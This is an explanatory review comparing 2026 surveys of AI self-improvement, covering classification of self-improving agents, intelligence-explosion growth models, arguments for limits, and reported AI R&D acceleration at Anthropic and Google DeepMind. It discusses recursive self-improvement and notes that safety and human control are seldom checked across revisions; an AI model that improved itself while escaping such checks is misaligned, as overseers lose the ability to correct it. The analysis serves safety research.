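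The search depended on the wording of titles and abstracts at the time, so it missed some relevant work, including the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents. To check whether this mattered, Chen and colleagues coded 20 well-known works, 18 of them from outside the search. Eight claimed a better improver, but only the Self-Taught Optimizer had compared an earlier and a later improver from the same start at a matched budget. The shortage of swap tests therefore isn't limited to the papers the search found. It also doesn't show that the other improvers failed to improve, because their papers report no swap test that could show this.

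### Evidence about updates, successors and improvers

Another survey from October 2026 separates the claims that such experiments can support. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, begin with a standard description of machine learning:

$$h = \mathcal{A}(B, E)$$

A learning system $\mathcal{A}$ turns experience *E* into a policy *h*. *B* is the inductive bias, the preferences that select a policy when the experience fits more than one. After a single French invoice, for example, the billing agent could conclude that all dates put the day first or that only French ones do, and *B* determines which conclusion it draws. A function *U* updates *B*. In Pu and colleagues' definition, recursive self-improvement requires the system to improve *B* by itself and also to revise *U*. *U* corresponds roughly to the improver in Liu and colleagues'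 formula. People may still approve the changes.

Each update has four stages: diagnosing a limitation, proposing a revision, evaluating it and putting it into use. The system can apply the same four stages to *U*. Evidence can then concern three levels:

- At the level of an individual update, the question is whether one change helped. The billing company could test the rule about French dates on invoices that played no part in writing it.
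- At the successor level, the question is whether later versions keep the benefits and what else they inherit. After 200 new rules, the agent might read French dates well but take so long to search its notes that it misses other things.
- At the level of meta-improvement, the question is whether a revised improver makes better updates than the old one.

Success at one level doesn't guarantee success at the next. Pu and colleagues cite research in which a growing collection of skills made it harder for an agent to find the right one and lowered the agent's performance. Each skill could still have passed its own test. Similarly, a long line of successful successors is evidence at the second level but not at the third, as the billing company's monthly records showed.

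The survey also examines whether safety, security and human control survive each revision. It finds that studies of revised improvers concentrate on capability gains and seldom check these properties in the same system.

For meta-improvement, Pu and colleagues recommend paired continuations, essentially the swap test, in which the old and the new improver each continue from the same system on matched budgets. They add that researchers should report total resource use separately, because a matched budget covers using an improver but not creating it. MetaRSI-v1, for example, keeps the budget for revising its improver apart from the budget for using it. Its comparison of 7.2 points against 4.9 therefore measures what the revised improver can do once it exists. If the billing agent spent 20 hours rewriting its procedure and the new version saved one hour a month, the company would recover those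 hours after 20 months, if nobody replaced the procedure before then.

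## How the same five systems are classified in different surveys

Self-Refine, STaR, Voyager, the Darwin Gödel Machine and AlphaEvolve are well known enough that several surveys classify them, often differently. An asterisk marks a placement inferred from a survey's definitions.

| System | Gao and colleagues | Ren and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | Context, during a task | Listed under prompts, but outside the definition* | Deployed behaviour | Output |
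| STaR | Model, between tasks | Model* | Trained policy | Model |
| Voyager | Prompt, memory, tools, multi-agent architecture | Tools* | Deployed behaviour | Scaffold |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Prompt, single-agent architecture | Full scaffold* | Deployed behaviour | Scaffold and improver |
| AlphaEvolve | Prompt, tools, single-agent architecture | Full scaffold | Research process | Output |

The first column combines two tables. In one, Gao and colleagues list 24 methods, including Voyager, the Darwin Gödel Machine and AlphaEvolve, and mark which parts each one changes. Self-Refine and STaR appear only in the other, which lists Self-Refine as updating the context and STaR as updating all the weights.

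All four surveys treat STaR as a change to the model, and they mostly agree that Voyager changes its scaffold. They disagree much more about the other three systems, even though they describe how those systems work similarly. The disagreements come from four choices about how to classify.

### Whether the change has to last

Self-Refine keeps nothing after a task. The definition by Ren and colleagues excludes it for that reason, but the one by Chen and colleagues does not. Liu and colleagues put such methods in a separate category for outputs. Gao and colleagues require persistence in principle, but their category of proto-evolution includes "feedback-driven prompting", so it covers Self-Refine.

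Reflexion stores its criticisms for later attempts. Chen and colleagues name it and Self-Refine together as the origin of output refinement, while Liu and colleagues place Self-Refine under outputs and Reflexion under memory. Separating them is useful because a stored criticism can mislead the agent on its next attempt, and somebody may have to find and delete it.

Whether a change persists across tasks depends on what counts as a new task. Gao and colleagues describe Reflexion as adapting within a task, because its notes guide further attempts at the same problem. Those notes outlast an attempt but not necessarily the task. A claim that a change persists should therefore specify what the change outlasts, such as an attempt, a task or a user's session.

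The choice also affects how large the field looks. The largest group among the 1,250 papers that Chen and colleagues collected is about models that criticise and revise their own text and reasoning. A survey that strictly applied Ren and colleagues' definition would leave out much of this work.

### Whether to classify the product or the producer

AlphaEvolve produces better and better programs while changing little about itself. Liu and colleagues classify it by what it produces, so they list it under outputs. They list EvoX, another system that searches for better solutions, under both outputs and the improver because it also changes its own rules for varying and selecting candidates.

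Chen and colleagues classify AlphaEvolve by the kind of work it does, placing it in their research-process category, which covers improvement that compounds across systems instead of within one. The category fits Google's use of AlphaEvolve on the code that trains Gemini. It fits less well when a delivery company uses AlphaEvolve to plan its routes, because producing a better routing program doesn't make AlphaEvolve better at writing the next one.

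The other two surveys classify AlphaEvolve as though it mainly changed itself. Ren and colleagues cite it as an example of updating the full scaffold. Gao and colleagues mark it as changing its prompt, creating and improving tools, and changing the architecture of a single agent. The prompt mark is reasonable because AlphaEvolve can evolve some of its own instructions. The tool marks make sense only if the programs it writes count as its tools, but those programs belong to the user. In their text, Gao and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve improves "specific algorithms", whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine modifies its own codebase.

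The output label is the most accurate of the four for most uses of AlphaEvolve. It would mislead only readers who took it to mean that the results are temporary, as they are in Self-Refine. A faster algorithm found by AlphaEvolve can stay in use for years. The label covers both systems because it describes what changed, regardless of how long the change lasts.

### Whether the evaluator is part of the system

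None of the five systems is built to improve its evaluator, so none belongs in Chen and colleagues' evaluator category. Whether feedback counts as internal or external still depends on where each survey places the boundary between a system and its evaluator.

Gao and colleagues list STaR's feedback as internal, while Liu and colleagues discuss it under environmental feedback. Each label describes part of the process, since the model writes the reasoning and an answer key determines which reasoning to keep. The second label is better for readers looking for systems with an independent check.

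By contrast, Gao and colleagues list Voyager's feedback as external, although only part of it is. The messages from Minecraft are external, but a second instance of GPT-4 approves the programs that the first one writes.

This second instance may also explain an odd entry in their table of changed parts. They mark Voyager under multi-agent architecture and leave the single-agent column blank, although only one agent plays the game. They may have counted the copies of GPT-4 that write programs and judge the results as separate agents. If so, they place the evaluator inside the system in this table and outside it in the other.

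Even then, the architecture mark is hard to justify, because it is supposed to show what a method actively evolves, and Voyager's arrangement of models stays the same. SkillWeaver, which builds a similar library of skills for using websites, has no architecture mark. The Voyager entry could be a mistake.

The boundary matters more when a system changes its evaluator. Meta-Rewarding trains a model to answer questions, judge its answers, and judge those judgements. Ren and colleagues place it under model improvement because they treat a judge that is also being trained as part of the process that produces feedback. Liu and colleagues discuss it under evolving feedback.

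The surveys also differ in how they classify the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which evolves agents together with their evaluators. Chen and colleagues discuss it under both deployed behaviour and evaluators. Liu and colleagues list its evaluation under the improver, which they define to include both the mechanism that proposes changes and the one that evaluates them. A reader who searched only for "evaluator" could therefore miss it in Liu and colleagues' survey.

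### Whether a system can have several labels

The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own code, which can affect almost any part of the scaffold. In one table, Gao and colleagues mark it only under prompt and single-agent architecture. They leave the tool columns blank, although one of its best-known changes was a better file-editing tool. In their second table, they list it as updating tools, workflows and prompts, so a count of systems that change their tools depends on which table is used.

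Liu and colleagues mark both the scaffold and the improver. The scheme by Gao and colleagues has no column for the improver, the mechanism that makes the changes. Marking the improver is only partly right, because the rules for choosing parents and keeping versions stay fixed.

The surveys also have different rules for combining labels. Gao and colleagues allow several marks per method, and Voyager has six of a possible nine, more than any other method in their table. Liu and colleagues also combine labels. Ren and colleagues say that scaffold changes can occur together, but sort methods that train a model by the main signal. Chen and colleagues allow a system to belong to several categories but count each paper only once, so their five counts add up to 1,250.

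A survey can reasonably give each system several labels or only one, but the resulting totals aren't comparable. If 100 systems each change two parts, the total is 200 with several labels and 100 with one. Using one label may also make a category look unimportant when many systems have it only as a secondary feature.

Adding a second axis doesn't always capture the differences that a single label misses. Chen and colleagues put Self-Refine and the Darwin Gödel Machine under the same label. Their second axis, the human's role, treats unaided self-criticism as a closed loop, which would make a method for revising drafts seem more autonomous than an agent that rewrites its own code.

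### Questions for placing a new system

A reader can avoid most of these disagreements by answering five questions before choosing a label:

1. What belongs to the system? Decide whether it includes the evaluator, any second agent that makes changes, and the programs or documents it produces.
2. Once the task is over and the temporary material is gone, what inside the system is different? If nothing is, the system has improved only its output.
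3. Which parts changed? Record every one, whether weights, prompts, memory, tools or control code.
4. Does a changed part help to make the next change? If so, note which steps in making changes stay fixed.
5. What decides that a new version is better? Note whether the system can alter this evaluator and whether people review its decisions.

In AIDE², a 2026 system, an outer agent repeatedly rewrites a research agent. Whether AIDE² improved itself depends on the first question, which is what counts as the system. It did if the system includes both agents, but not if the system is only the research agent, because then another agent made the changes. The remaining answers here assume that the system includes both.

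The changes to the research agent's code persist after the main run. Liu and colleagues say these changes affected its search strategies and memory mechanisms, so the changes are to the scaffold.

The fourth answer is no, because the human-built outer agent did all the rewriting in the main run of AIDE². The evaluator was fixed too, since the outer agent rewrote the research agent, not the scoring. The run is therefore a lasting scaffold improvement made by a fixed improver and judged by a fixed evaluator.

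The four surveys' labels would still differ. By their definitions, Gao and colleagues would probably choose single-agent architecture, and Ren and colleagues would probably choose the full scaffold. For Chen and colleagues, the research agent's work belongs to the research process, but the changes to its code could also count as deployed behaviour.

Liu and colleagues mark both the scaffold and the improver for AIDE². The improver mark goes further than the main run supports, since they also say that the outer improver stayed fixed. The mark fits the ignition test better, although the researchers, not AIDE², replaced the outer agent in that test.

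## How the categories compare with the vocabulary of an intelligence explosion

The labels for AIDE² show which parts changed and what changed them, but not how quickly the changes came or whether each one made the next come sooner. Speed was a main concern of the first writers on self-improving machines, and their vocabulary only partly matches the surveys' categories.

### The older terms

In 1965 Good used the term "ultraintelligent machine" for a machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity, and wrote that such a machine would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. Ren and colleagues note that Good offered the idea without a mathematical or algorithmic framework, and later writers tried to supply one.

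Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, used the term "seed AI" in the early 2000s for a system built to improve itself. As *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) summarises the idea, the system has to expand its capacity to improve, not just get better at its tasks. Unlike Good's machine, a seed AI can start with modest abilities.

Yudkowsky also described an intelligence explosion in terms of the return on cognitive investment. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) paraphrases this as a process in which effort to improve cognition accelerates the returns from that effort.

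In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom separated the effort from the difficulty:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort that people or the system itself put into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Suppose an AI company's design effort doubles because AI now does half the work, but each further improvement takes three times as much effort. Progress falls to two thirds of its old speed, even though AI is helping to improve AI.

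The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy distinguished three terms in 2015. Self-modification changes a program's code without necessarily making it better, as when a computer virus rewrites itself to avoid detection. Self-improvement raises performance within a fixed algorithm and brings diminishing returns. Recursive self-improvement also raises the program's ability to improve itself. Zhang and colleagues relabel the last two as "weak" and "strong" recursive self-improvement, which is confusing because the weak kind isn't recursive.

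*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill, distinguishes three kinds of explosion by how much of the supply chain AI improves. In a software explosion, AI improves algorithms and data but runs on existing chips. In an AI-technology explosion, it also improves chip technology. In a full-stack explosion, it also expands chip production.

### Where the surveys have a matching category

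| Older term | Nearest survey category | What the category leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Ultraintelligent machine | None | The term describes a level of ability, and the surveys sort kinds of change |
| Seed AI | Improver, in the scheme of Liu and colleagues | How far the system can go from its starting point |
| Return on cognitive investment | None, though a swap test compares the returns from two improvers | Whether returns grow over many rounds |
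| Optimisation power | The human role, in the scheme of Chen, Wang and Qu | How much of the design effort comes from AI |
| Recalcitrance | None | How much harder each further gain becomes |
| Self-modification | Any change to the weights or scaffold | Whether the change helps |
| Self-improvement | Model or scaffold, with a fixed improver | Little |
| Recursive self-improvement | Improver, or the third stage of co-evolution described by Zong and colleagues | Whether progress accelerates |
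| Software explosion | Research process, model and scaffold | Whether progress accelerates |
| AI-technology explosion | None for chip technology | The hardware loop |
| Full-stack explosion | None for chip production | The hardware and manufacturing loops |

The categories correspond only loosely to optimisation power. If AI writes all of a company's code and an engineer approves each change, Chen, Wang and Qu would classify the process as human-in-the-loop, even though nearly all the optimisation power could come from AI.

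The gap for hardware is larger. If AlphaEvolve designed a better chip, the chip would count as an output under Liu and colleagues' definitions, and Chen, Wang and Qu could perhaps stretch their research-process category to include it. Neither label would show that the chip made all later AI research faster. Neither scheme has a category for chip production. Surveys of agents can reasonably leave out factories, but a development process could then look fully automated in every survey category while people still controlled how fast new chips arrived.

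The categories also leave out money. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which better AI raises revenue, the revenue pays for computing power and data, and those inputs produce better AI. This loop can speed up progress even if no agent edits itself.

### Which update rules can change

Recursive self-improvement requires a change in how a system improves, so a formula can express it only if something in the update rule can vary. The surveys' main formulas differ on this:

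| Survey | Update rule | How the rule can change |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | $\Pi_{j+1} = f(\Pi_j, \tau_j, r_j)$ | It can't, because the same *f* applies after every task |
| Ren and colleagues | $\tilde{\Sigma}_{t+1} = \mathcal{I}_{\Sigma_t}(\Sigma_t; \mathcal{S}_t)$ | The improver's code is in the scaffold that it edits |
| Zong and colleagues | $S^{t+1} = \Omega^{t+1}(S^t, \tau^t)$ | A separate revision process replaces Ω |
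| Liu and colleagues | $X^{(k+1)} = \mathcal{I}^{(k)}(X^{(k)}; \Phi^{(k)})$ | The improver can take itself as the target |

Suppose the billing agent learns to test each new rule on old invoices before saving it. In the last three formulas, this change appears as a new version of $\mathcal{I}$ or Ω. In the first, it may change the agent Π but not *f*.

The first formula could allow for changes in how an agent learns if *f* meant "run whatever learning procedure the agent has stored". Then *f* would stay the same while its effects changed, as a processor stays the same while running different programs. But Gao and colleagues have no symbol for the stored procedure, which is the part that would change, so a reader couldn't tell from the formula whether a system had improved its way of learning or had only learned more.

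The other three formulas also differ in how many levels they need. Zong and colleagues use a process Γ to revise Ω. They give Γ a version number but no rule for how it changes, so they leave open what revises Γ. The remaining two formulas avoid this extra level because the improver can edit itself, an advantage they share with Schmidhuber's Gödel machine.

A formula can represent recursion without showing whether progress is speeding up, because these version numbers don't measure time. Version 10 of an improver could arrive an hour or a year after version 9.

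### Why recursion need not bring acceleration

A growth model makes the difference clear. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains a common version that comes from a 1995 model of research by the economist Charles Jones. With its constants left out, it is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta} \cdot A^{\lambda}$$

*A* is the efficiency of AI, measured by how much research it can do with a given amount of computing power. The left-hand side is how fast *A* rises. Computing power stays fixed, and AI does all the research.

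The factor $A^{\lambda}$ represents that research labour. If AI becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. When λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. λ is usually lower than 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work.

The factor $A^{1-\beta}$ represents the effect of earlier discoveries. A higher $\beta$ means each further percentage gain is harder to find, because researchers have already made the easier discoveries.

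In this model, each doubling of *A* takes $2^{\beta-\lambda}$ times as long as the one before. If λ is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months, three values of β give very different futures:

| | β = 0.8 | β = 1 | β = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling relative to the last | 0.87 | 1 | 1.19 |
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 10.4 months | 12 months | 14.3 months |
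| Fifth | 6.9 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Tenth | 3.4 months | 12 months | 57 months |
| Time for all ten | 5.8 years | 10 years | 24.6 years |

All three columns describe recursive self-improvement, because every gain in efficiency adds to the labour that produces the next gain. Progress accelerates only in the first column. In the third, AI keeps getting better at research, but the problems get harder faster than it improves.

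In Bostrom's terms, if every doubling of *A* counts as one step in intelligence, this model's optimisation power is $A^{\lambda}$ and its recalcitrance is $A^{\beta}$. Progress accelerates when optimisation power grows faster than recalcitrance. MetaRSI-v1 shows on a small scale that a better improver doesn't guarantee accelerating progress, since its revised improver beat the original while its gains shrank. Liu and colleagues likewise warn that a few generations of better improvers don't imply sustained acceleration.

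Ord adds that a model of efficiency describes an explosion in AI labour. A company could run a million copies of a mediocre researcher and still not have a brilliant one. But the AI could also work on becoming more intelligent, so Ord treats the model as something of a lower bound on what could happen.

### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" where they can, because people use it for anything from a technology that helps improve itself to one that has fully automated its own development. They define self-sustaining acceleration as a state in which AI can speed up its own progress without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour or training compute.

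Their condition uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%. They add up two loops:

$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

Here $\dot{A}$ means $dA/dt$, and *C* is the capability of AI. The first term is the direct effect of existing algorithms on the search for new ones. The second is the indirect effect, in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better algorithms. In the growth model above, the first term equals 1 − β and the second equals λ. With λ at 1, the sum is 1.2 when β is 0.8 and 0.75 when β is 1.25, so only the first case meets the condition.

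Even if machines took over all of AI research, progress could still slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough. Cunningham and colleagues therefore reject Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

The elasticities can also change during a run. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use 50 hours of computing time, and AI can speed up only one of them. Even if AI cut that process to zero hours, the total would fall from 100 hours to 50, so efficiency could at most double. Progress might accelerate at first and then stall until AI learned to speed up the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt.

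They also separate narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. AI could get rapidly better at speeding up training code without getting much better at running a hospital. The distinction matters when reading the surveys because many of their examples are in coding and mathematics, where acceleration could appear long before it does elsewhere.

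In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate of how close AI was to self-sustaining acceleration. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks, and assumed that a given proportional increase in research effort raises algorithmic efficiency by about the same proportion. On that assumption, acceleration becomes self-sustaining if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by more than 15%. Anthropic's engineers had reported a fourfold gain in productivity from using Claude, whose score had risen by 16 points since February 2025. That works out at about 9% a point, which is below the 15% threshold.

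The comparison is useful but has two problems. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the true return even further below 15%. But the 9% is an average over the whole period, and they say the return has been rising. If the entire fourfold gain had come during the last 8 of the 16 points, the return over those points would have been about 19%. They therefore don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

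### How long each round takes

The growth equation treats progress as continuous, as though each discovery immediately helped with the next. In practice, an agent has to finish a change before using it. Ord calls the time for one cycle of the feedback loop the generation time, and shows that it determines which kinds of explosion are possible.

In the β = 0.8 column of the table, each doubling takes so much less time than the last that infinitely many would fit into 7.7 years. Efficiency would then become infinite on a particular date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Few if any researchers expect this to happen literally; they expect something to prevent it. A minimum generation time would be enough. If training a new model always took at least a week, only finitely many models could exist by any given date, so *A* would still be finite.

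Ord's exact condition for a singularity is that the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. If the *n*th round takes 1/*n* years, the total time grows without limit, so there is no singularity, however large the gains. If the times shrink slightly faster, as $1/n^{1.01}$, there is a singularity even if round *n* adds just 1/*n* to *A*.

Growth can be faster than exponential without a singularity, and Ord thinks this is much more likely. In one possible sequence, growth is exponential at first, at the speed of human research. As AI takes over the work, generation times fall and the growth rate rises. Once generation times reach their minimum, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate, and then levels off as AI approaches some limit.

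Ord roughly estimates the generation time as seconds for a scaffold, months for a model's main training, and decades for a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips. Many of the surveyed systems use the quickest loop, improving the scaffold. Ord doubts that this loop can go far alone. An agent that keeps redesigning its own scaffold around a fixed model might make some progress, but it would probably run out of useful changes. The Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE² both kept their models fixed, so neither tests whether a scaffold and a model that improved together would run out of useful changes as quickly.

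Whether progress is accelerating also depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose the billing agent's accuracy rises from 90% to 99% in one month and to 99.9% in the next. In percentage points, the second gain is a tenth of the first. But the agent's error rate fell tenfold each month, which looks like steady exponential progress. Shrinking percentage-point gains are weak evidence of a slowdown unless the gains also shrink on other reasonable scales.

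Very fast change doesn't require an explosion either. Ord gives the example of AI that makes research ten times faster but never speeds it up further. The curve would have the same shape as before, but each year would bring a decade of progress.

### Arguments that self-training has a limit

Growth models assume that a system can keep finding improvements. Zenil and colleagues ask where the improvements would come from if a model learned only from its own output. Let *Q* be the probabilities that the current model gives to its possible outputs, and let *R* be its successor's. If the successor trains on a perfectly representative sample from *Q*, its expected error is

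$$H(Q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, R)$$

$H(Q)$ measures how unpredictable the current model's output is, and the successor can't change it. The second term measures how much *R* differs from *Q*, and is zero when they are identical. The best possible successor is therefore an exact copy. If the billing model reads a certain kind of date correctly 60% of the time, an exact copy will also be right 60% of the time.

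Real samples are finite, which makes things worse because some rare outputs will be missing by chance, and the successor never learns them. In a simple model where each generation copies the frequencies in a sample of *N* outputs from the previous one, average diversity falls by a fraction 1/*N* each generation. With 100 examples per generation, about 37% of the original diversity remains after 100 generations.

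Both results assume that the successor is trained only to imitate, and majority voting breaks that assumption. If the billing model is right on 60% of its attempts at a question, the most common answer over many independent attempts will nearly always be right, and training on that answer can make the model more accurate without any outside data. Where the model is usually wrong, the same method makes it worse. Zenil and colleagues could reply that voting adds an objective, which needs its own analysis. This is fair, but it means that the imitation result doesn't limit self-training in general.

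They also use the data-processing inequality, a theorem which implies that computation can't add information about the outside world beyond what its inputs contain. The billing agent can't work out a new customer's date format by thinking harder if its records contain no information about it.

The theorem limits the total information, though, and a system may be using very little of what it has. Suppose a coin is in one of eight closed boxes. Its position is worth three bits, and the contents of the boxes already determine it. Opening four boxes yields two bits on average, and further searching yields the rest without adding anything to the boxes. Similarly, known axioms already determine whether a proof is valid, but finding the proof may take an enormous search. An AI system could improve a great deal in mathematics through such searches before the theorem became a practical limit.

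Zenil and colleagues accept most of these points. They agree that self-play, proof checkers and timed runs of a program all provide outside correction, even when a model generates nearly all the data. Their paper's title suggests that self-improvement is not near without "symbolic model synthesis", which they define broadly enough to include a neural network that builds and tests explicit structures such as programs and equations. AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine both write and test programs, so the argument gives little reason to expect either to stop improving. It applies better to a loop in which one model supplies the tasks, the answers and the judgements. The hardest case is an evaluator that has to improve along with the agent, because the outside correction could then gradually disappear.

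### The introspection threshold

Another argument for a limit concerns how well a system can describe itself. In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann observed that simple machines can build only machines simpler than themselves, and argued that machines above some critical size can build equally or more complex ones. His self-reproducing machine needed a working part and a stored description of that part.

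Zhang and colleagues propose introspection as a similar threshold for sustained self-improvement. They define it as a system's ability to simulate its own operation and choose what to modify. Kleene's second recursion theorem shows that a program can obtain and use its own source code. They use this theorem to construct a program that runs a copy of itself inside a simulated computer and can rewrite any part of its code. They also prove that no procedure can decide, for every possible rewrite, whether it is an improvement.

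Zhang and colleagues think today's language models have only "quasi-introspection". The models can monitor some of their own behaviour, but they haven't been shown to have complete access to their own workings or the authority to change them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this is a judgement about how the models are built and doesn't follow from Kleene's theorem alone. They have no numerical measure of the threshold, so they can't say how far below it a model is.

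Whether a system can inspect itself depends on what counts as the system. A language model can't inspect its weights while it answers a question, but an agent could have a tool that opens the file containing them. Most of the agent's scaffold is text or code that it could read directly. The Darwin Gödel Machine didn't have to simulate itself in advance, since it could test each new version. The undecidability proof doesn't prevent this, because a system only needs to find some changes that help, not a method that works for every change.

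Their evidence that self-improvement levels off is also open to other explanations. Self-Refine has nothing to check its answers against, and a weak evaluator could stop progress even in a system with perfect self-knowledge. Zhang and colleagues say that no deployed system has convincingly reached Yampolskiy's third level. MetaRSI-v1, a research system, arguably did so on a small scale without complete introspection. Whether a system could keep doing this indefinitely without complete introspection is still an open question.

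### The path to superintelligence, and what researchers expect

The full title of the survey by Gao and colleagues ends "on the Path to Artificial Super Intelligence". Their diagram of this path runs from language models through agents and self-evolving agents to a "hypothetical" superintelligence. They call it a "conceptual trajectory" and say that the directions beyond self-evolving agents remain open.

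The survey's definition of superintelligence isn't entirely clear either. The abstract describes it as performing beyond the human level across many tasks, while the introduction says "at or above" that level. The survey's formula doesn't settle the question, since it doesn't measure the speed of progress or compare the agent with people. The survey also calls full autonomy an aspirational goal.

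The title therefore rests on the plausible idea that systems which learn from experience can go further than fixed ones, and it doesn't follow from the methods the survey reviews. Self-evolving agents may still be on that path, but showing it would take evidence about rates, such as the elasticities that Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate.

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers about these questions in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, and nine were academics. The others worked elsewhere in industry or for nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar route, in which AI first becomes very good at coding and then takes on more of the research.

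Only two interviewees clearly dismissed the idea that AI could achieve recursive self-improvement, but 16 of the interviews included doubts that technical constraints would allow explosive growth. Eleven mentioned computing power as a limit, and five mentioned data. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Those at the companies may have known more about recent progress, though people who believe in rapid progress may also be more likely to join such companies.

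Fifteen participants distinguished coming up with good research ideas from carrying them out, and many expected the first to be harder to automate. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones. One researcher at a leading company described a "bootstrapping level", which depended partly on whether a model could evaluate and rank its own answers. These views fit the emphasis on evaluators in several of the 2026 surveys.

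The results are hard to compare with the growth models because the definitions differ. The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as self-sustaining, exponential growth in AI capabilities. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for capabilities that reach infinity in finite time, and Ord's analysis of explosive growth starts where growth becomes faster than exponential. A participant could expect an explosion by the interviewers' definition and reject one by the other two.

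The sample was small and not random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 who took part came through personal contacts or recommendations. The interviews are also old for this subject. Several participants saw the length of task an AI could complete as a key measure. Systems could then manage tasks of one or two hours, but not yet projects of 40 hours or more. By September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues had reported that recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, but still had low success rates on complex debugging.

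## What the surveys' evidence leaves out

The surveys review published experiments, most of them on a single agent. The companies that build the leading models hold much of the best evidence about whether AI is speeding up AI research. The published experiments also provide little evidence about other research needs, such as computing power, and few measure whether an agent becomes more dangerous as its scores rise.

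### Anthropic's rate of progress

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, training, headcount and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff were very uncertain, and said that 1.3 or 3 times the old rate wouldn't surprise them.

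The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Analysis | Rate since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 |

METR suggested two possible reasons for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier results may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

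METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, if the rate rose from 1 to 2, it would have reached only 1.2 without AI's help. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors besides AI had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described early signs that this might change.

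Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, with the stated reason that it could help other developers move faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts, and details of what might slow the research down. The last omission is especially awkward because METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026), but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

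A survey that collected every public document would also have missed how close Anthropic thought AI was to doubling the speed of the company's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August said this had not yet happened. The private version gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup and said the speedup might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

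The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress plausibly caused by AI. Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Anthropic said in an amended stock-market filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, but it based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

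### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind, by contrast, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of its own AI research and development. Its safety report for a new model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), also said that some parts of the work were becoming automated while people remained involved. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend. The company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

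The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains at the end of November. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* reports that AI agents already controlled part of the computing power used to develop the next Gemini models.

Both accounts can be true. AI could contribute a lot to each new model while progress stays at its old speed, for example because the remaining improvements are harder to find. Kavukcuoglu was also using the term loosely, for AI that helps build its successors. The stricter definition requires that this help make the lab better at producing further improvements, and neither the share of code that AI writes nor the share that people steer can show that. The remark came weeks after the report, so things may have changed in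 between.

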